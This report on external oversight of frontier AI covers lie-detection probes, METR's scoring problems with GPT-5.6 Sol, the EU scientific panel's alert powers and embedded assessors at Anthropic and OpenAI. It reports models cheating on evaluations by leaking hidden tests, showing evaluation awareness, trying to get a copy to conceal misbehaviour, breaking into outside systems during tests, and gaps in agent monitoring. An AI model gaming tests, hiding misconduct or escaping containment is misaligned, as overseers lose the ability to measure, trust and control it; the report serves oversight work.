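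The high scores also depended on training the detectors on the same kind of lie they were tested on. On other kinds, such as denying knowledge to a user who has announced a harmful purpose, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. On one kind, the detectors for two of the models did no better than guessing. When detectors had access to internal layers, more training data slightly lowered the average score on these other kinds of lie, probably because the detectors learned details specific to the original lies. Nobody can be sure what form deception would take in a new frontier model, so 0.67 is a more sensible expectation than 0.99.

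The experiments have other limits. The first two tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs, and none of the three measured a dangerous capability. The researchers also knew the correct answers, which real auditors often do not. They suggest audit length as another resource to study but did not vary it, so the paper cannot show how many days of black-box testing equal one day of white-box testing.

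Extracting the internal data for the main lie-detection test took 2.4 GPU-hours, or 2.4 hours on one graphics processor. White-box tests can therefore be quick to run once someone has built the detectors and collected labelled examples. Reviewers can do much of that work before a model arrives, as the British institute does with its cyber tests, though some detectors would still need fitting to the new model.

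### Three estimates for one model

Even with good access, a test can fail to produce a usable number. The evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that METR (2026) published on 26 June produced three very different estimates of the same ability.

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon. METR measures or estimates how long each task would take a skilled person, gives the tasks to a model, and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. The time horizon is the human working time at which the curve reaches 50%, so a model with a two-hour horizon should succeed half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that a two-hour horizon does not mean the model itself works for two hours.

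GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with its standard scaffold. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden method instead of solving the task. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests, and in another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored these attempts.

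| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given; beyond the test's reliable range |

METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust, and the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. The first is roughly level with the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. In full-time work, 270 hours is nearly seven weeks, and the upper end of the middle estimate, 11,400 hours, is more than five years.

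Each rule has a flaw. Counting a cheat as a failure assumes the model could not have solved the task honestly, which the attempt does not show. Counting it as a success gives credit for a skill the task wasn't meant to measure. Discarding the attempt left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, and it had few long tasks to begin with. After an expansion in January, METR (2026) had 228 tasks in its suite, only 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more.

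The method had worked better on less capable models. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, METR estimated 162 minutes, with an interval of 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that range is less than five times the bottom, and nearly all the suite's tasks were short enough to be informative.

METR's post does not say how long METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but R&D World describes the access as pre-deployment. METR could use the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards, and could read the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up its Codex software, answers to METR's questions about risk, and information on internal incidents. METR's model access was roughly AL1 on the proposed scale, though some of the information it received went beyond that level.

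Deeper access would probably not have resolved the disagreement over the number, which was about how to score attempts METR could already see. More time might have helped, because METR thought the wording of the prompts and tasks could affect how often a model cheats. With a few spare weeks, testers could fix the bugs, clarify the rules and run the long tasks again, though the model might then find new ways to cheat.

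METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is reasonable when a measurement fails, but it makes the conclusion less independent, since some of the evidence came from the company under review.

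OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication. METR said it did not change its conclusions as a result, but acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A panel that cites this evaluation should give METR's judgement and the reasons for it, and should include the 11.3 hours only if it also gives the other two figures.

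### Errors that extra runs do not remove

Repeating a test does not correct an error that goes in the same direction every time. Two common causes of such errors are evaluation awareness and under-elicitation.

Evaluation awareness can hide most of a model's misbehaviour if the model behaves better when it notices a test. Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of real uses, but recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will see misbehaviour in about 1% of runs, and after 10,000 runs they will be very confident in a figure that is ten times too low. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research had this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose low rates of deception might have partly reflected awareness of the test.

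METR saw substantial awareness of the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, which it could read because it had access to the raw chain of thought. It praised OpenAI for not training the model to make its reasoning look better, since such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. METR was also somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because worse tendencies would probably have shown up too.

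But this reassurance may not hold for later models. OpenAI had reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. If a later model appeared much better behaved, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. METR considered this impossible to check in a traditional pre-deployment test, because testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems. A longer black-box review would not provide that access, which is one argument for giving assessors employee-like access.

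Under-elicitation means testers fail to bring out everything a model can do. Under the European Commission's Code, testers should avoid this by matching the skill of the people likely to misuse the model and by giving the model the same sort of tools it will have in use. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared developers' practice with these standards and recorded some relevant steps, such as flexible token limits in cyber tests.

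The first standard is demanding. In its rules on protecting models from theft, the Code describes a capable non-state attacker as about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. If a group like that spent three months trying to misuse a model, it would put in about 600 working days. Three testers working for 20 days each would put in 60. Automation and prepared tools can narrow that gap, and testers have some advantages, including access to helpful-only variants. Even so, a low score after four weeks is weak evidence of what such a group could achieve.

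Poor elicitation and deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, make a model look less capable than it is, while undetected cheating makes it look more capable. Reviewers therefore can't call a score a lower bound unless someone has read enough transcripts to rule out cheating.

### What reviewers can claim after 2, 10, 20 and 60 days

No published study has measured how the strength of a finding grows with both time and access. Charnock and colleagues come closest, by describing what testers can do in one to three weeks and in 20 business days or more. Four entries in the table below are based on their descriptions. The other eight, marked "inferred", extend the same reasoning and the evidence above to cases that no source covers.

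The table assumes that the team stays the same size, has prepared its tasks and comparison scores, and receives the version the company will release. The "black-box" column includes access to a helpful-only variant and the chain of thought, and its entries would be weaker without them. Sixty working days is about twelve weeks, longer than a leading model typically stays in the lead, so most reviews of that length would have to continue after release.

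| Working days | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A bypass or a completed attack is possible, if testers find one. A low score supports no claim. (Inferred) | The same, with better estimates of how often the model gives a particular short answer. (Inferred) | The same, plus warning signs from existing detectors, which need follow-up. (Inferred) |
| 10 | The model has certain obvious vulnerabilities, and its capabilities are roughly at a certain level. | Light fine-tuning does or does not raise scores on prepared tasks. (Inferred) | Internal signals agree or conflict with the model's answers on known kinds of test. (Inferred) |
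| 20 | Basic assurance: standard methods found no obvious vulnerability beyond those reported. | More reliable estimates of capability, and of how safeguards hold up under targeted attack. | Prepared white-box methods did or did not find hidden abilities. (Inferred) |
| 60 | Precise scores on new, purpose-built tests, and perhaps an uplift study. Evaluation awareness could still bias them. (Inferred) | A fair estimate of what a skilled group could achieve by retraining the model. (Inferred) | Probably the most accurate assessment of risk available, but no proof of safety. |

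## The European Union's scientific panel

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can order a developer to provide access to a closed model and fine it for refusing. British testers need the developer's permission, and formally so do American ones. On 1 June 2026 the Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 outside experts, who can urge it to use those powers. The panel is advisory, but it has more formal powers than its counterparts elsewhere. Its warnings go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, which normally has two weeks to decide whether to act.

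### The sixty members

Article 68 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, provides for the panel. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the detailed rules, which allow up to 60 experts serving renewable two-year terms. The European Commission (2025) sought the full 60 in its call for applicants. Recruitment was slow. The call opened on 16 June 2025 and closed on 14 September, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), and the Commission took another eight and a half months to announce the experts it had chosen.

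The Commission must choose one to three nationals of each EU country and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which belong to the wider European Economic Area. It may leave a country out if nobody qualified applied, or if filling the seat would leave a gap in the panel's expertise. At least four-fifths of the members must come from these 30 countries. On the Commission's list, 49 of the 60 do, one more than the minimum. Every EU country has at least one member, and seven have three. The 11 members from outside the area come from eight countries, including Canada, the United States, Britain and China.

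Zenner, an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, criticised these quotas in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025), before the Commission made its choice. He doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus could each supply an expert ready to deal with the most advanced models. He wanted specialists who had tested such models from outside the companies that develop them, and complained that earlier European expert groups had consisted of generalists.

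The Commission did find some people of the kind he wanted, such as Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research. The quotas are based on nationality rather than workplace, so Hobbhahn has a German seat although Apollo is based in London. Yoshua Bengio, who joined Britain's first advisory board in 2023, has one of the two Canadian seats. Most members work in universities.

The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland as chair and Nicolas Moës of Belgium as vice-chair. Under the rules, the Commission formally appoints them. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, run the secretariat.

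Members serve as individuals and may not take instructions from anyone. During their term they may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare their interests and any relevant interests of close relatives, and the Commission publishes the declarations. Members also sign a confidentiality declaration and follow the EU's rules on classified information. The Commission can dismiss those who break these rules.

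The independence rule is hard to apply because people often gain experience with unreleased models by working for a developer or testing under an agreement with one. The rule covers a member's own contracts during the term, so a former employee of an AI company can join. Its wording does not make clear whether a member may work for an organisation that has such a contract. The Commission applies a broader standard when it appoints someone to evaluate a particular model, and must consider shared staff, resources and ownership, and any contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. An expert could therefore be eligible to vote on an alert but not to run the tests that follow.

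Members receive a fee only for work that the AI Office has requested and the Commission has appointed them to do, either as rapporteur (the member who leads a task) or as a contributor. They may start work on an alert at any time, but the rules offer no fee for work they start themselves. Members may therefore have to work on alerts, the panel's most urgent function, unpaid and alongside their jobs.

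### How a qualified alert works

A qualified alert is a formal warning from the panel to the AI Office that a model may pose a systemic risk. The *Article 90* page of the European Commission's online edition of the Act lists two grounds for an alert. The panel must have reason to suspect either that a model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that it meets the conditions for being classified as a model with systemic risk.

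Classification brings extra duties, such as assessing and reducing risks and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations) to train it. The Commission can also classify a smaller model with equivalent capabilities or impact. This second ground is therefore most useful for a model that the AI Office has overlooked, perhaps because a small company trained it cheaply. The panel would normally rely on the first ground for a new flagship model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

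"Reason to suspect" is a low standard that suits a short review, because the panel doesn't have to estimate how often an attack succeeds or show that the developer broke the law. One completed attack in ten attempts could support a suspicion if the members can also explain who in the EU would be at risk. Because the risk must be "concrete" and "identifiable", evidence that a model is very capable probably isn't enough on its own for an alert.

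An alert must name a contact at the company, describe the facts and the panel's reasons, and include anything else the panel considers relevant. A majority of all members must support it, which means 31 votes in a full panel of 60, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. The panel's rules of procedure can allow a silence procedure, in which a proposal normally passes unless members object by a deadline. That could save days, but members who missed the email might then be counted as supporting a serious accusation.

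The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to act. After informing the European AI Board, which represents the member states, it can request information, begin an evaluation or ask the company for corrective measures. If it does none of these, it must close the alert. During the two weeks it can also ask the panel for more evidence, and the alert then does not count as complete until the panel supplies it. The rules do not limit how often the AI Office can do this.

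The deadline requires the AI Office to answer an alert but not to act on it. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163*, a law firm's copy of the Act's explanatory text, says that alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but under Article 90 the Commission only "may" use its powers. Another weakness is that the European Commission's rules require the AI Office to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for information, but not when it closes an alert. Panel members would benefit from asking for written reasons anyway.

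### Requests for information

The panel may need a company's documents to decide whether to issue an alert, but it cannot demand them directly. The European Commission's *Article 91* page states that the panel can ask the Commission to request them on its behalf. The rapporteur for the task makes this request, and at least one-third of the members (20 in a full panel) must authorise it. The rapporteur has to show that the panel cannot do the task without the information and that the request asks for no more than necessary. The AI Office weighs this against the need to protect the company's trade secrets and answers within two weeks, though it can again extend this period by asking for more detail. The Commission then sets the company's deadline, since the Act gives no standard one.

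Only an officially appointed rapporteur can make the request, so members who prepare an alert on their own initiative would first need to be appointed by the institution they hope will act on it.

Once the documents arrive, only the rapporteur and the contributors may read them. The rules normally provide for two contributors, so three people would see evidence on which 60 may have to vote. If all three supported an alert, they would still need the votes of 28 colleagues who had not seen the documents. Restricting access sensibly protects trade secrets, but most of the panel would be judging a summary. To make that judgement easier, the three could state how strong the evidence is and what would change their minds, without revealing anything confidential.

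### Evaluations and fines

If documents are not enough, the AI Office can test the model. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, it must first consult the AI Board, and can then test either to check whether the company complies with the Act or to investigate systemic risks, "in particular" after a qualified alert. The words "in particular" mean the AI Office can act without waiting for the panel.

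The European Commission set out the practical details in July 2026 in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which took effect on 10 August. The Commission may ask for any access that suits the purpose of the evaluation, including access to the model's weights, its source code, the servers that host it and everything the company's employees can reach. This would be AL3 on the scale that Charnock and colleagues proposed. They had found no precedent for that level in January. The company may not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the tests. The Commission can also make it switch off logs of the testers' activity where necessary to protect the evaluation, whereas the British institute has to negotiate for that protection.

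The Commission can hire outside evaluators from a standing list of experts who answered an open call, or through a public tender. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, without another selection procedure, which is probably the fastest option in a crisis. The company may object that an evaluator lacks the required expertise or independence, but the rules do not suspend the tests while the Commission considers the objection. A panel member who takes on an evaluation may have to give up related panel work, because the Commission must check that one role will not compromise the other.

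A company that withholds access or information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The 7% ceiling mentioned in some news reports, such as The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, is for other violations of the AI Act, such as the use of banned AI practices, and does not apply to companies in their role as providers of general-purpose models.

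The Commission can fine a company only if it finds that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently, not merely because its model is dangerous. It must give the company at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings. In an emergency, if there is a risk of serious damage and the company appears at first sight to have broken the Act, the Commission can act sooner by ordering interim measures, including keeping the model off the market. Neither the British institute nor the voluntary American review has any such power.

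### An alert on a new model, day by day

Suppose a company releases a model on day 0. Within a few days, an outside security team publishes evidence that the model can break into the kind of network many European hospitals use. Panel members check the evidence, draft an alert and win the panel's vote to send it, and the AI Office decides to have the model tested. The law sets only two of the periods in this timetable. The 20 working days of testing come from the Code of Practice's example for a company's own evaluations, and the remaining figures are assumptions.

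| Step | Calendar days | What sets the length | Ends on day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members check the evidence and draft an alert | 10 | Assumption | 10 |
| The panel votes | 4 | Assumption | 14 |
| The AI Office decides whether to act | 14 | Legal maximum for a complete alert | 28 |
| The AI Office consults the Board and the Commission orders access | 7 | Assumption | 35 |
| The company provides access | 7 | Assumption; the Commission sets the deadline | 42 |
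| Experts test the model | 28 | Code of Practice's example | 70 |
| The Commission writes preliminary findings | 7 | Assumption | 77 |
| The company responds | 21 | Legal minimum before a fine | 98 |

The testers would finish on day 70, three weeks after a typical leading model loses its lead. A fine could not come before day 98.

Two common complications would lengthen the process. If the AI Office asked for more evidence on day 24 and the panel needed a week to supply it, the two-week period would end on day 45 instead of day 28. Requesting documents before the alert would add 32 days: four days to win the support of 20 members, two weeks for the AI Office and two weeks for the company. In a fast-moving case, the panel should therefore issue an alert on public evidence if it can, and leave document requests to the investigation.

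The law would also allow a much quicker process. If the panel verified the evidence in five days and voted in two, and the AI Office decided in three, the alert stage would be finished by day 10. If it then took three days to consult the Board and order access, two for the company to provide it and ten to run a set of automated tests, the first result would come on day 25. But that schedule requires available testers and the kind of preparation that the British institute does before a model arrives.

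### The panel's first six months

The panel's first urgent work concerned models that companies were still testing. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test. Anthropic then reported that its Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems, also during tests. On 31 July, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, officials said that both companies had told the Commission before telling the public.

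On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible. The agenda covered loss of control over models, how well people can monitor what a model is doing, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, Virkkunen mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations as well as at OpenAI and Anthropic.

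In Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen said that the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their safeguards, use of outside evaluators and monitoring of models, according to VietnamPlus' *OpenAI và Anthropic phải giải trình về sự cố an ninh mạng*. The requests followed the panel's advice, Punto Informatico reported. By early November the companies had replied and the AI Office was analysing their answers, Virkkunen said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

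The panel then contributed questions to a further set of requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to report every case in which a model had breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed in their risk assessments and security. Virkkunen said the Commission sent these questions on 6 November, four weeks after the special meeting, but Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing Bloomberg, dates the approach to October.

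The questions suited a panel without a laboratory. Virkkunen told ECO that the companies did report incidents, but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. That limits what any questionnaire can reveal, since a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. The AI Office would need access to the companies' logs to find such incidents.

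It is also unclear how far the Act covers such incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, replied that the law does not make clear how to treat incidents during development, according to VietnamPlus. The Commission's interpretation would help the regulator catch accidents, but the regulator could intervene only after the model had got out. A panel that wants to examine a model before release would need a different legal argument.

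The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November, at its second regular meeting, 25 weeks after its members were appointed. In the morning the AI Office reported on its first enforcement actions and on where it needed scientific advice. In the afternoon the members discussed the scope of their initial work in five areas: evaluations; cyber risk; harmful manipulation and wider social risks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; and loss of control.

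The European Commission's account of the panel's work, published two days later, mentions no qualified alert. The panel had probably not issued one by then, although the rules allow the Commission to withhold confidential opinions. The AI Office had already begun asking about the summer's incidents, so an alert would have added little beyond a two-week deadline.

The unnamed sources in the Bloomberg report said that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic might open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

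### Claude Mythos and the speed of access

The Commission had neither the panel nor its enforcement powers when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and it was slow to obtain access to the model. Within eight days of the announcement, British ministers were citing their own institute's tests. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that in May the Commission still had no access after "four to five meetings" with Anthropic. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, would not say whether it had asked for access.

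OpenAI offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model without being asked, and Regnier called that an ideal outcome for the talks with Anthropic too. The Commission had not yet decided who would use the access, but Regnier named the AI Office, the EU's cybersecurity agency and the Commission's digital department as candidates. He gave no details of how they would keep the model secure, which Anthropic could reasonably have wanted to know before handing over a powerful hacking tool. The Commission's poor preparation may therefore have contributed to the delay, along with Anthropic's reluctance.

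The Commission reportedly confirmed an access agreement with Anthropic around 1 June, about 55 days after the announcement and more than two weeks after the British retest.

The new powers would have helped only modestly. If the panel had existed in April and followed the timetable above, the AI Office would have decided on 5 May and Anthropic would have provided access on 19 May, 13 days earlier than the reported agreement. The testers would have finished on 16 June. Panel members could not have tried the model themselves, because Anthropic had restricted it to selected partners, but the company's warnings and the British results would have given them ample reason to suspect a risk.

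In response to Mythos, Farrell recommended combining British-style technical expertise with the EU's regulatory powers, and strengthening the scientific panel and third-party evaluations, according to a summary in The EU AI Act Newsletter. The newsletter pointed out that Britain's approach relies on developers' goodwill, while the AI Act gives the AI Office a legal basis for some oversight of Mythos if Anthropic plans to deploy it in the EU.

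The panel and the AI Office could set up much of a rapid-response system without a new law. The panel could name small groups for each kind of risk in advance and agree on a quick voting procedure. The AI Office could draft a standard access order, prepare a secure place to run the tests and decide who would be on duty. A tender for outside evaluators would supply staff and equipment that individual professors lack, but the Commission would have to sign the contracts before an emergency, because running a tender takes longer than most of the steps it is meant to speed up.

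### Part-time experts behind a full-time regulator

A panel like this is arguably too slow. It is large, its members have other jobs, and 31 of them must agree before it can issue an alert. After nearly six months, they were still deciding what to work on first. A testing institute with permanent staff can start testing a model the day it arrives.

The panel's defenders can argue that its members do not need to test models quickly, because they can prompt a regulator that has staff, legal powers and the right to hire testers. The timetable partly supports this, since the panel's own work takes 14 of the 70 days before the tests end. Full-time members might save a week, while a faster AI Office and a prepared testing team could save several weeks.

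But the panel does not direct the regulator. The AI Office can ask for more evidence or close an alert, and it controls the panel's access to company documents and helps run the secretariat. If the AI Office were reluctant to confront a company, the panel could force it to make a decision but not to investigate. Such reluctance is a realistic possibility when the company is American. Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could worsen tensions with Washington, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American businesses.

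The panel's members can probably contribute most between model releases, as the British institute's outside advisers do. They can review the AI Office's test plans, help set thresholds for each risk and agree on what evidence would justify an alert. The scoping work of 23 November was therefore useful, though it would have helped more before the summer's incidents.

Preparation cannot solve the problem of a developer keeping a model out of Europe, as Anthropic did when it withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from organisations outside the United States. The Commission interprets the Act as applying once a model is on the EU market or has escaped and affected that market. A panel member worried about Mythos 5.1 could have proposed an alert, but the AI Office would have had a weak legal basis for demanding the model.

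## Assessors placed inside AI companies

The Commission's questionnaires about incidents like the Hugging Face break-in could only collect what the companies had noticed themselves. To find the rest, someone would have to work inside the company and read its logs. An embedded assessment is an outside review by people with employee-like access inside an AI company. In September 2026, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, set out how developers should run one. (Jacob Charnock also led the work on the three access levels.)

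### What outside tests miss

Most outside testers send prompts to a new model over the internet shortly before its release. This shows them the model's capabilities but not how the company uses it internally. Developers use their most capable models to write code, run experiments and grade other models, often with fewer restrictions than customers face and sometimes within reach of the model weights. The danger depends on the models' permissions, the software that monitors them and how quickly someone reads its warnings. A model built only for internal use may never go through a pre-release test.

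A company's own figures on monitoring can be misleading. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of its internal traffic went unmonitored, but its monitors did not run on the cyber tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. An outsider could have found that gap only by checking which activity the monitors covered.

In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the company's system for monitoring its agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR thought one of them would have been very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic fixed another within a day. In October METR reported on a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, which also found new vulnerabilities.

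The Hugging Face investigation in July and August was harder. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, initially had two days at OpenAI's offices and ended up with six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to examine. They could not query the model involved, and the transcripts were missing about a tenth of the agents' activity. Reading the transcripts alone in six days would have meant about 72 a day for each person. They handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers.

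### Seven design questions

Charnock and colleagues list seven questions that a developer and its assessors have to settle, with a recommendation for each.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do assessors examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; the agents' security controls and permissions; model alignment | All three, as a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | Infrastructure; staff; documents | All three, with the same access as employees doing similar work |
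| How long do they stay? | A fixed period; until they meet agreed criteria; continuously | Continuously, with flexible periods as a stopgap |
| When do they assess? | When the developer chooses; on a schedule; after certain events; unannounced | All the time, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Access rights; security rules; independence; legal protection | Agree on all four beforehand |
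| What do they publish? | Nothing; a statement that the review took place; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious concerns? | Nobody in particular; a senior safety employee; the board or a similar body; a government body | The senior employee, then the board; government as a later step |

They chose the three areas because recent incidents had exposed weaknesses there and outsiders can hardly examine them without employee-like access. For monitoring, assessors would check whether the software covers the agents' riskiest activity, detects harmful behaviour, and gets warnings to a reviewer in time. METR's March exercise covered the software but apparently not how people handled the warnings.

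To test security controls, assessors would try to get an agent out of its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it. They would also check whether agents can obtain passwords, data or computing power that their tasks don't require. Charnock and colleagues knew of no trial of this kind of assessment. Companies may resist it because the details assessors need would also help an attacker.

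Assessing model alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended, requires the most expertise. Assessors would test versions saved during training as well as the finished model, because a model can learn to hide a behaviour without losing it. They would also judge whether the company's alignment methods are likely to keep working on the models of the next three, six and twelve months. A second opinion could be valuable, because Anthropic's automated tests did not detect severe misalignment in a model called Hacker-Opus, which had a strong tendency to join in a simulation of the Hugging Face attack.

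The most demanding recommendation is to keep assessors at the company continuously. A fixed visit is easier to staff and budget for, but the assessors may run out of time just as they find something, and the company's systems will have changed by the next visit. Inspectors of nuclear sites and food factories deal with changes between visits by arriving unannounced. This is hard at an AI company, where visitors may first need vetting and company laptops. Having assessors there every day also makes it harder for a company to tidy up for an inspection.

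A developer would have to grant assessors' requests for further information unless it had a specific reason not to, and it would have to tell them that reason. It could redact sensitive details from their reports, but not findings that were merely embarrassing. Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block a report altogether. This might persuade more companies to take part, but it would remove much of the public benefit. Their recommended terms give assessors editorial control instead.

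### How familiarity saves time

When Charnock and colleagues argue that embedding assessors saves time, they mainly discuss incidents. Embedded assessors already have contracts, accounts and some knowledge of the systems, so they can start work at once if something goes wrong. The same reasoning applies to a new model. A newly arrived team with 20 working days may spend several of them on setup that an embedded team finished months ago.

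More importantly, assessors can start before the model is finished. They can test saved versions while training continues, so their work need not delay the release. The length of the final review then matters less, because they only need to check what has changed since the previous version. Early testing also provides evidence that a longer review at the end cannot. During one phase of training OpenAI's o3, for example, the rate at which the model said it was being tested rose from 2% to over 20%. An assessor who tested only the final version could measure the higher rate but would not know that this phase of training had raised it.

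Nobody has measured how much time embedded assessors would save on a new release. An uplift study would still take weeks, and the final version of the model would still need some tests of its own. Knowing Anthropic's systems also helps little when a government asks about a model from Google or a new Chinese model with published weights. Charnock and colleagues leave ordinary pre-release tests to outside testers because such tests usually require only an external interface. A panel would therefore still need a testing institute to answer questions about what customers or criminals could do with a model.

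Quarterly reports are also slow compared with the pace of releases, since nearly two leading models could be released and superseded between reports. A panel with a deadline would benefit more from calling the assessors than from reading their latest report, if the assessors' contract allows them to speak to the panel.

### What Anthropic set up

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He promised them desks, company laptops, ongoing access, and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's internal risk-assessment teams. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

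Anthropic acted first. On 15 October it gave six METR employees hardware, office space and access to internal tools, as CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the redacted material.

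Anthropic's external evaluators fall into three tiers. METR is the only organisation in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but, like METR, may publish without permission. In the lowest tier, organisations such as SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. A panel considering an external evaluator's finding should therefore ask which tier it came from.

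Anthropic compared the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, replied in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get teams of examiners with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expected six people to spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents. Another difference is that bank examiners work for a regulator, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

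### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced pilots with four organisations. Each has a different task.

Of the assignments with a stated length, Apollo Research's is the longest. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six staff to spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls. They will look at whether training encourages such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

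METR will search for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed. The two have provisionally agreed that METR will also assess OpenAI's monitors, but they have not agreed on the scope of that assessment.

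Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December judging how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are. It hopes to return in early 2027 for a fuller assessment.

Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. The arrangement is closer to technical assistance than to an audit.

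The terms are much tighter than METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing access promised | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Comparable to internal risk teams | Agreed models, periods and questions | A handful of models and selected tests |
| Conversations with staff | As with a colleague, outside a few categories | Pre-approved staff | Pre-approved staff |
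| Redactions | Narrow, predefined categories | Confidential information, including supporting evidence | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | No veto | Conditions on using what staff say | No results on internal-only models |

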